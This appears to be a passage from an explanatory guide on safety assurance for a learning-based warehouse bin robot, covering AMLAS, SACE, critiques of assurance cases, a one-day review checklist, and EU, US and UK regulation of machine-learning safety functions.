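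The second stage deserves particular scrutiny because the stop-sign score combines missed signs, false signs and position errors in a single number. The team must show that a score of 0.90 satisfies the separate requirement for each. Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise measures as an open question. Other teams have applied AMLAS to sepsis treatment, emergency braking and wildfire alerts, which shows that people can follow the method but not that it reduces accidents.

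AMLAS covers only one component, so even a flawless argument about the shelf detector would not show that the brakes work. SACE, the York procedure used earlier to define the operating context, provides the argument for the whole robot. Hawkins and colleagues start with the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. They divide it into a claim about operation inside the operating context and another about operation outside it, whether a person has taken control or the robot has left the context by accident.

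The argument for operation inside the context starts with hazards, uses them to set requirements for the whole machine, and then breaks those into requirements for its subsystems. At each level, the team shows that the design meets every requirement and has not introduced new dangers. In the bay, "the arm does not strike a packer" leads to "the arm stops when a person is within 1.5 metres", which leads to "the detector reports a hand at the shelf within 0.1 seconds". AMLAS starts from that last requirement.

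SACE ends before the robot enters service, but its top claim covers the robot's whole life. The packing bay's team therefore has to complete the argument with its control charts, retests and rules for pausing.

### AMLAS for reinforcement learning

AMLAS was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, such as detectors. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no fixed set of examples, and its actions change what it encounters next. AMLAS-RL, published by Imrie and colleagues in July 2025, adapts the method for such policies. In the third stage, instead of assembling three datasets, the team writes one plan for training, one for the developers' own tests, and one for verification by a separate team. The developers do not see the verification plan. The requirements for data carry over to the simulator, which must be accurate and cover enough of the operating context.

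The researchers tried the method on a simulated wheeled vehicle that had to reach a goal before its energy ran out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in eight unsafe zones. Its reward rose as it approached the goal, and it received a small penalty for each step in an unsafe zone and a large one for a collision.

| Requirement | Developers' test, 1,000 trials | Verification, 500 random starts | Verification, 250 starts near the obstacle |
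|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Collide in no more than 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle appeared to meet all three requirements until the verification team started it 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It then failed two of them, and Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third stage to reconsider the plans. This is a good reason to have a separate team search for failures, since the vehicle would have passed if tested only from random starting positions.

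A careful reviewer should also question the passing results. With 304 successes in 500 trials, the 95% confidence interval for reaching the goal runs from about 56% to 65%, so the test did not establish a rate of at least 60%. The requirement for unsafe zones limits the time spent in them during any single mission, but the results are averages, and an average of 15.5 steps is compatible with many missions that exceeded 20.

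The verification team also built a simplified mathematical model from 5,000 further trials, and it gave similar figures. However, the paper's formulas for this check swap the codes for collision and arrival, so as written they require the vehicle to collide in at least 60% of missions. The reported results suggest that the calculation used the right codes, but an independent reader should check for such errors before anyone relies on the proof.

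### A nuclear glovebox and six regulators

Few teams have published an attempt to use SACE on real equipment. *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) describes one for a glovebox, a sealed container for handling hazardous material. The UK Atomic Energy Authority had fitted it with two robot arms. The AI that would identify radioactive samples and decide how to process them was hypothetical, so the team could explore the safety argument with the nuclear regulator without putting anyone at risk.

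In one scenario from the team's analysis of the AI's decisions, an arm carrying an object keeps moving along its path even though its own mounting frame is in the way. The collision could break the glovebox's seal, so the team wrote a requirement that the arm keep a safe distance from the frame.

The team cut its scope to four activities because there were so many scenarios: moving the arm, grasping an object, preparing to cut a sample and classifying objects. It did not analyse the hazards of other tasks. When the paper appeared, the project was about 40% complete, and the team expected the additional safety case to roughly double the time spent on safety assurance. SACE calls for teams to validate the results of each stage, but the team found no specific guidance on how to do this. The team relied on peer review to judge whether its decision analysis was complete.

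Mulvana and colleagues conclude that SACE can't be applied after the hardware has been chosen, because the analysis should shape the design. Their project started with existing hardware, as they expect most nuclear projects will. The packing bay has the same problem, because the operator is buying a finished robot. The operator can still change the layout, the task and the safety controller, but it should ask the vendor for the early analysis instead of reconstructing it.

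The team's most useful finding may be that fixed, pre-programmed behaviour could easily have replaced many of the AI's decisions. The same may be true of the bin robot. For instance, if the conveyor never moves, a conventional program could lower the bin onto it, and the case would need less evidence about the learned policy.

The regulators and assurance bodies at the 2024 Manchester workshop came from workplace safety, nuclear power, rail, shipping, aviation and environmental protection. With researchers and engineers, they discussed how the case for an autonomous inspection robot should differ from one for a machine with a human operator. Abeywickrama and colleagues report several answers:

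- The nuclear group wanted safety claims limited to the parts that are actually autonomous, proven technology elsewhere, and hardware that compensates for software errors.
- The rail group wanted the case to cover trespassers and theft, which a human operator can often handle better.
- The underwater group wanted evidence that performance does not decline over repetitive work, and a clear account of who is responsible after a failure.

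Participants also expected a safety case early in the design, a comparison of several designs, and evidence in proportion to the complexity of the robot's job. A robot in a single packing bay should therefore need less paperwork than one at a nuclear site. The report keeps the bodies' answers anonymous, so readers can't treat any answer as a particular regulator's policy. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), which compares several robot projects, still lists acceptable assurance for autonomy in nuclear settings among the unsolved problems.

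### What critics say, and how to answer them

The most damaging criticism of assurance cases is that people write them to justify decisions they have already made. By the time the bin robot's case is ready, the operator has paid for the machine and promised customers faster deliveries. The case's author will look for evidence that the robot is safe, and will probably find some. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that rubber-stamp a system. They want the case to begin with the design and record how each risk changed it.

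*Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends recording "defeaters" (reasons a claim might be false) and what the team did about each. For example, somebody might object that temporary staff in December pack bins unevenly. The team can test uneven bins, exclude them from the operating context or leave the objection open, but it can't delete the objection. *Assurance 2.0* bases confidence on the number and severity of the defeaters that the team has dealt with. Severity should count for much more than number, because otherwise an author could look thorough by answering 50 trivial objections.

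Authors are rarely the best critics of their own work, so an outsider should add objections too. Mulvana and colleagues suggest a panel drawn from the customer and the regulator. For the bay, the panel should include a packer, who knows about shortcuts that no engineer has seen. A reviewer whom the manufacturer pays and can replace is not fully independent.

A tidy diagram can also hide weak evidence. The boxes for stopping and detection look the same, although the stopping claim rests on a calculation, a proof and measurements, and the detection claim rests on 12 movements of a dummy's arm. The tree shows detection as a single branch, although the rule against carrying a bin above a person also depends on detection. One remedy, used in a set of tools called CLARISSA, is to colour each part of the diagram according to how much doubt remains.

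A reviewer who is 95% sure of each of the five subclaims should usually be less sure of the main claim, because it needs all five to be true. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures* normally adds the doubts together, which here gives 25% doubt and leaves 75% confidence in the main claim. If the doubts were independent, confidence would be about 77%. It could approach 95% only if the subclaims tended to be false together.

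The sum is useful for deciding where to work next. Suppose the doubt about detection is 40% and the other four doubts are 5% each, for a total of 60%. Halving the doubt about drops reduces the total to 57.5%, while halving the doubt about detection reduces it to 40%. Another thousand test moves would therefore reduce the total much less than the floor scanner would.

These percentages are judgements, though, and their precision is misleading. A NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, found little evidence that any proposed method of calculating confidence would be trustworthy in practice. Supporters of these methods usually offered an example that gave a plausible answer, rather than a controlled experiment or a historical study. CLARISSA's own developers use the numbers to find weak parts of a case, not to make the final decision,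 and the packing bay's team should do the same.

Finally, the document goes out of date. Engineers call a safety case that nobody consults after approval "shelf-ware". Lee and colleagues point out that when an AI system depends on a model that another company maintains, that company can change the model without the system owner's knowledge and invalidate the evidence. If the vendor installed version 1.1 remotely, the bin robot's operator could lose much of its case.

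To prevent this, the team can connect each subclaim to data from the bay and agree on what would reopen it:

- Drops: the running total of drops reaches 6.
- Stopping: a brake check finds a stopping time above half a second.
- Detection: a packer presses the save button because the arm kept moving near somebody.
- Hazards: an incident or near miss does not match any hazard on the list.
- Change: an alteration to the machine or bay comes to light that nobody had recorded.

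When the policy is updated, the team should reopen every subclaim whose evidence came from the old version. While a subclaim is open, the team should treat it as unsupported and restrict the robot accordingly.

These answers address only the doubts that somebody has noticed. Even after the repeated rounds of assurance that Burton and colleagues recommend, the packing bay's team can't show that its list of hazards is complete or that packers will behave next year as they do now. The team should state both gaps beside the main claim, where the person who approves the robot will see them.

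### A checklist for a one-day review

A reviewer with eight hours can't check everything, so most of the time should go on the claims whose failure could injure someone.

| Time | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Read the main claim and compare its machine, software version and site with the robot on the floor | The evidence comes from another version or site |
| 1 hour | Walk round the bay with a packer and note anything missing from the operating context | People routinely do something the case excludes |
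| 30 minutes | Assume every subclaim is true and try to imagine a serious accident anyway | It is easy to imagine one |
| 2 hours | Choose the subclaim that matters most for injuries and trace it back to the original records and videos | The team can produce only a summary |
| 1 hour | Check that each result answers its claim, and that the team fixed the criteria and number of trials beforehand | An average supports a claim about the worst case, or failed attempts are missing |
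| 30 minutes | Look for evidence or equipment that several subclaims share | One faulty sensor would undermine several branches |
| 1 hour | Read the recorded objections and add at least three | All are minor, or none led to a change |
| 30 minutes | Ask for this week's drops, stops and alarms, and compare them with the conditions for reopening a subclaim | Nobody knows where to find them |
| 1 hour | Write a decision: accept the claim, accept a narrower one or reject it, with reasons | The only reason to accept is that the robot has already arrived |

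## Meeting what regulators and standards require

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires the manufacturer to compile a technical file, sign a declaration and, for some learned safety functions, bring in an outside assessor. EU law does not require an assurance case by name, though one may persuade the people who run the packing bay. The regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Robots that lawfully reached the EU market before then can stay on sale, so a buyer should ask which of the two laws a machine follows.

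### The route to the EU market

A manufacturer has to complete six steps before it sells a robot in the EU, or starts using one it has built for itself.

1. It assesses the risks. It sets the machine's limits, including foreseeable misuse, identifies the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe an injury would be, and decides which risks to reduce.
2. It works out which essential health and safety requirements apply and designs the machine to meet them. It has to remove hazards where it can, then add protection such as a safety controller, and only then warn people about the remaining risks.
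3. It chooses technical standards. If the EU's Official Journal lists a standard under this law, a machine that follows it counts as meeting the requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer may use another method, but then has to describe it.
4. It compiles the technical file and keeps it for at least ten years.
5. It carries out the conformity assessment, the legal procedure for showing that the product meets the requirements. For most machines, the manufacturer does this alone. For some, it needs a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved to assess products.
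6. It signs the EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the machine's compliance, and attaches the CE mark.

One essential requirement is that designers of control systems pay particular attention to ensuring that no "piece held by the machinery" falls. The bin robot's limit of 1 drop in 200 moves does not obviously satisfy this. Under the regulation, if the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective fully, the design must come as close as possible. The manufacturer would therefore need more than a low drop rate, and could point to the rule against carrying a bin above anyone, which makes a drop less likely to injure someone.

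### Extra rules for machines that learn

The regulation has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some degree of autonomy. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and movement space. The bin robot's safety controller could enforce the movement space by stopping the base at the edge of the bay. The task is harder to enforce, because a laser scanner can't detect that the arm has picked up the wrong bin. People must also be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. In its risk assessment, the manufacturer must cover the hazards it can foresee from the way it intends the behaviour to evolve.

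Another requirement, which applies to all control systems, is that neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazardous situation, including while the machine is learning. This does not ban learning on site, but a manufacturer would find numbered, tested releases much easier to defend than nightly retraining.

The law also affects the event recorder, because the robot must support keeping data on the decisions of software-based safety systems for one year and a log of safety software versions and interventions for five. In the earlier illustration, the team kept saved camera images for 90 days and smaller logs for two years. Two years would be long enough for the log of overrides but too short for the version history. If a learned detector triggers the stops, 90 days may also be too short for the images, because nobody could check the detector's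 decisions without them. The regulation requires these records exclusively to demonstrate conformity to an authority, so packers could cite it against a manager who wants to use them to time breaks.

Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must also communicate to operators "what it is going to do and why". The bin robot can show what it is going to do by displaying the arm's planned path. Explaining why is a problem, because a learned policy's written reasons may be unreliable, and displaying them just to satisfy the requirement could mislead operators.

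The bin robot drives itself, so the rules for autonomous mobile machinery apply too. It must either work in an enclosed zone or detect people and obstacles nearby, and some robots need both. If a remote supervisory function is relevant, the robot can't operate unless that function is active. The supervisor may use the function only to start the robot, stop it or move it to a safe position. A vendor that wants remote staff to steer the arm through difficult grasps would therefore need a separate control mode, with its own risk assessment.

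### When the manufacturer needs an outside assessor

The regulation lists six categories of product that a notified body must always assess, two of which concern machine learning. One covers separately sold safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The other covers machines with such systems built in.

The manufacturer can choose between three procedures. In a type-examination, the notified body examines the technical file and a representative machine, and the manufacturer then ensures that later machines match the one examined. The notified body can instead assess the manufacturer's whole quality system or examine each machine individually. A type-examination makes sense for a robot sold in the hundreds, and individual examination for a single custom installation.

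Both machine-learning categories apply only when the learned system performs a safety function, so a learned policy that only does the robot's ordinary work may fall outside them. On the bin robot, the safety controller is meant to prevent injuries. If that controller uses laser scanners and conventional logic, the manufacturer can do its own assessment of the whole robot, even if the policy is opaque.

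The rule would make sense if the safety controller could prevent every serious injury, but the controller can't stop a badly gripped bin from falling on a packer's foot. The rule also gives manufacturers a reason to describe a learned component as a productivity feature. A reviewer should ask what would happen if the component failed, and whether anything else would protect the people nearby.

Even when the law requires outside assessment, the assessment may cover only a small part of the robot. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) advise assessors that, for machines with a built-in learned safety system, the assessment procedure covers only that system. A certificate for the bin robot's hand detector would therefore not cover the robot's drop rate. Type-examination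 certificates last at most five years, and the manufacturer may need further approval if it retrains the detector before then.

### The dispute over "self-evolving behaviour"

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing company, describes a narrow reading that covers only systems that keep learning after sale, and a broad reading that also covers systems whose parameters changed during training but are now fixed. Most machine-learning products are of this second kind. Intertek argues that the term covers much more than many technologists would assume. It has a commercial interest in the broad reading, which would create more work for testing companies.

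The text supports both readings. The rule on risk assessment refers to hazards that might arise during the machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which seems to mean change after sale. The word "self-evolving" would also add almost nothing to "using machine learning approaches" if every trained model counted. On the other hand, the regulation justifies outside assessment partly by the uncertainty in existing methods of risk assessment, which is just as great for a detector that stopped learning before it was sold. The narrow reading would also leave few products in the categories, because the rules already restrict safety systems that change themselves.

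The table shows what each reading would mean for the bin robot.

| How the robot detects people | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Laser scanners and conventional logic; only the bin-moving policy is learned | Manufacturer assesses the robot | Manufacturer assesses the robot |
| Built-in learned detector, fixed after training | Manufacturer assesses the robot | Notified body assesses the detection system |
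| The same detector, sold separately as a safety component | Manufacturer may assess it if harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body does | Notified body assesses it |
| Built-in detector that keeps learning in the bay | Notified body assesses the detection system | Notified body assesses the detection system |

The third row differs from the second because the regulation puts devices that detect people on a different list, whatever technology they use. Manufacturers of products on that list can avoid using a notified body only if they fully apply suitable standards.

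The European Commission has not yet settled the dispute, but it is preparing a guide to the regulation with a group of experts. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2025) reported that its subgroup on AI safety functions had 41 members and planned three draft texts by January 2026. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's machinery experts approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, including one on cybersecurity, but the editorial group had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. IBF sells software for CE marking, but the page only reports the guide's progress.

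The guide won't be binding, so a court could read the law differently. The European Commission confirms in the minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) that the guide is purely supportive. IBF Solutions reports that four manufacturers' associations asked for the two machine-learning categories to apply later. The amendment the EU adopted in July 2026 did not postpone them.

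A manufacturer with a fixed learned detector therefore has to decide what to do before the law is clear. Assuming the broad reading would be prudent, because missing a required assessment could force the manufacturer to withdraw robots from sale, which is worse than paying for an unnecessary one. The manufacturer could also avoid the question by redesigning the robot so that no safety function depends on a learned detector. The floor scanner proposed for the bin robot's assurance case would achieve this.

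### How machinery left the AI Act's direct regime

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including some inside products that already have their own safety laws. These requirements apply directly to products in Section A of the Act's first annex, but reach manufacturers of Section B products through those products' own laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

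The Commission now has to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the following parts of the AI Act.

| Part of the AI Act | Duties to move into machinery law |
|---|---|
| Articles 8 to 15 | Risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
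| Article 17 | A quality management system |
| Article 19 | Keeping automatically generated logs |
| Article 72 | Monitoring the system after sale |
| Article 73 | Reporting serious incidents |

These duties will cover only high-risk systems. An AI system in a machine is generally high-risk if it is a safety component and the machine needs third-party assessment. The meaning of "self-evolving" will therefore affect both who needs a notified body and who has these duties.

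The bin robot's policy is harder to classify under the AI Act than under machinery law, because the Act's definition of a safety component includes parts whose failure endangers people, even if they aren't meant to protect anyone. A policy that can swing a 12 kg bin into a packer might qualify. Even then, the policy isn't high-risk if the robot needs no third-party assessment. But if the robot has a built-in detector that needs one, a lawyer could argue that the policy is high-risk too. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) give a general method for such decisions, but they date from May, before the amendment changed the definition.

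Until the delegated acts apply, the Machinery Regulation's existing rules hold from January 2027, including those on learning machines and notified bodies. The AI Act's own requirements won't apply in the meantime. Until machinery law has its own standards or specifications, a high-risk system that follows a harmonised standard under the AI Act counts as meeting the machinery requirements for high-risk AI. IBF Solutions reports that the first reference to such a standard appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. Parliament or the Council can still block a delegated act, and the amendment has no fallback if that delays the requirements beyond August 2028.

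The argument for the change is that manufacturers would otherwise have to satisfy two overlapping laws for one machine. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows workplace risks, describes the Machinery Regulation as now the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. A single risk assessment, file and assessor should save work, especially for small manufacturers. However, according to the amendment's introduction, the AI Act already lets companies combine its risk and quality procedures with those for the product, so the saving may be smaller than the argument implies.

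Trade unions object that the change could weaken protection for workers. There is some support for this objection, because the list of duties to be moved omits Article 26 of the AI Act. That article covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using one in the workplace. Employers would still have to consult the packers about new technology under existing EU workplace law, but the packers would lose a right specific to AI. The Commission must ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and unions will be able to judge whether it has done so when it publishes the delegated acts.

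### The state of the standards

Manufacturers rely on standards because the law's essential requirements are broad. For example, the law requires control systems to prevent hazardous situations but does not set an acceptable failure rate for a stop function. ISO 13849-1 defines the performance levels used earlier for the bin robot.

In April 2026, the European Commission reported that experts were reviewing about 670 existing standards for use under the new regulation. The Commission planned to add restrictions where a standard did not cover new requirements, such as those on AI. *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), from CECE, the European association of construction equipment manufacturers, says the Commission expected to list the first batch of standards in the third quarter of the year. A robot can follow a listed standard completely and still need other evidence for its learned safety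 functions, so a manufacturer should check the restriction as well as the standard's number.

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers the complete installation, so the packing bay needs both. The wheeled base adds hazards such as tipping over, and ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, is a closer fit for these. None of these standards gives the number of rollouts needed to show that a learned policy rarely drops bins, so the team has to provide its own justification for the 598-move or 950-move test.

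ISO 13482 covers robots that work closely with people outside industry. Its 2014 edition concerns personal care robots, such as those that fetch objects or help someone walk, so it isn't the natural choice for a packing bay. ISO 25785-1, which an ISO working group was drafting in 2025, is intended for industrial robots that must balance actively, including humanoids. It matters because ordinary robot standards generally treat a loss of power as safe, but a standing humanoid that loses power is not safe. A draft gives no presumption of conformity in the EU, so a company that cites one must still show how its robot meets each legal requirement.

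Standards and law can also conflict. At the April meeting, France warned that a draft revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard for assessing machine risks, seemed incompatible with the Machinery Regulation. The draft would allow alternatives where physical guards are impractical, while France reads the regulation as requiring barriers. Some participants argued that guards should not be the only acceptable solution. The outcome matters for robots that work without fences, including the bin robot.

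China has its own national versions of the ISO 10218 standards. In 2026, it published a framework for future standards on humanoid robots and embodied AI, one part of which covers safety and ethics. The framework sets out the standards that committees should write, but doesn't provide limits to test a robot against. A Chinese certificate does not replace the EU procedure, although the test results behind it may be useful in the technical file.

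### Matching the documents to the evidence

Most of the bin robot's technical file can come from work the team has already done. The table lists the main documents and records the regulation requires. (The bin robot's figures are illustrative.)

| Required document or record | Evidence for the bin robot | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| Description and intended use | Operating context: policy version 1.0, two-finger clamp, bins up to 12 kg, up to four adults | Foreseeable misuse, such as moving cardboard boxes |
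| Risk assessment, protective measures and remaining risks | Hazard analysis, with a requirement for each hazard | Hazards particular to this bay |
| Standards and other methods used | ISO 10218, ISO 13849-1, and the team's own tests of drops and detection | Restrictions on how far a standard covers AI |
| Calculations and test reports | 0.1 dangerous hardware failures per million hours; 20 measured stops; 60 approaches; 950 moves with one drop | Failed attempts missing from the reports |
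| Code or logic of the safety software, if an authority needs it | Stop logic and the proof of its properties | A learned detector has no readable rules |
| Description of an autonomous system whose safety depends on sensor data | Sensor limits, training data, development records and detection tests | Too few tests of hands between bins |
| Measures to keep later machines in conformity | Numbered releases and regression tests | Updates that the vendor installs remotely |
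| Instructions for use | Travel area, danger zones, light limits, restart procedure and training | Limits that staff have no way to check |
| Records of safety software and its decisions | Version log for five years; safety decisions for one year | Automatic deletion after 90 days |
| EU declaration of conformity | Signed statement identifying the robot, the law and the standards applied | Declaration for a different model or configuration |

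The row on software shows that the law fits learned systems poorly. The regulation defines source code as software in a form that humans can understand, but a learned system's millions of numerical parameters don't fit that definition. An authority assessing a learned detector will learn more from its development records and test results than from its parameters.

The file also lacks some of what an assurance case provides. The regulation requires test reports, but does not require the manufacturer to record objections to its own claims or explain how confident it is in each. The team should keep its assurance case as a guide to the file. Otherwise, an inspector may find 40 test reports and no explanation of which one supports the claimed stopping distance.

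### Separating the duties

The manufacturer has to complete the six steps and keep later machines of the same type compliant. A manufacturer that learns its robot does not comply must correct, withdraw or recall it, and must also inform the authorities immediately if the robot endangers people. Selling the hardware first and uploading the policy later does not avoid these duties, because the definition of machinery includes a machine that lacks only the software for its intended application.

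A bare robot arm with no specific application usually counts as partly completed machinery. It comes with assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation, and nobody may put it into service until the finished machine has its own declaration of conformity. An integrator combines equipment from different suppliers into a working installation. If the integrator connects the arm, base and conveyor so that they work as a single unit, it becomes the manufacturer of that unit and must assess risks that none of the suppliers could assess alone, such as the conveyor pulling a bin while the gripper still holds it.

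EU workplace law requires the packing bay's operator, as an employer, to assess the risks to its staff, provide suitable equipment, and train and consult them. A CE mark does not fulfil these duties, because the robot's manufacturer may never have seen the bay. The operator has to keep the walkway clear, check the floor for water and act when packers report that the arm came too close.

An operator can also become a manufacturer by making a substantial modification. This is a physical or digital change that the original manufacturer did not plan, and that creates a hazard or increases a risk enough to require certain new protective measures. Suppose the operator raises the arm's top speed from 1 to 1.5 metres a second. If the longer stopping distance requires an added scanner and a change to the safety controller, the operator must carry out a new conformity assessment for the modified robot.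 Adding the same scanner to an unchanged robot as an extra precaution would not normally count as a substantial modification.

The same test applies to software. A policy update that the manufacturer planned isn't a substantial modification, but a policy that the operator retrains without the manufacturer may be one if its new movements make additional protective devices necessary. Many changes will fall short of the legal threshold but still invalidate test results. For instance, a move to shinier bins probably needs no new declaration, but the team should repeat the drop test.

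### Workplace law in the United States and Britain

No federal agency in the United States approves industrial robots before sale. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety regulator, has no standard for robots. It relies on general rules, such as those on guarding machines and cutting their power during maintenance, and on employers' duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. Industry standards such as ANSI/A3 R15.06, the American counterpart of ISO 10218, help show which hazards the industry recognises. An American employer that buys the bin robot therefore has no official approval to rely on, so it needs the evidence about its own bay even more.

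In Great Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and visitors "so far as is reasonably practicable". This means an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 add duties on the suitability, maintenance and guarding of machines, and separate regulations from 2008 cover the sale of machines. These laws are worded generally enough to apply to learned policies, though none was written for them. If a floor scanner would prevent serious injuries at modest cost, the packing bay's operator would find it hard to justify leaving it out, even if the robot arrived with every required document.
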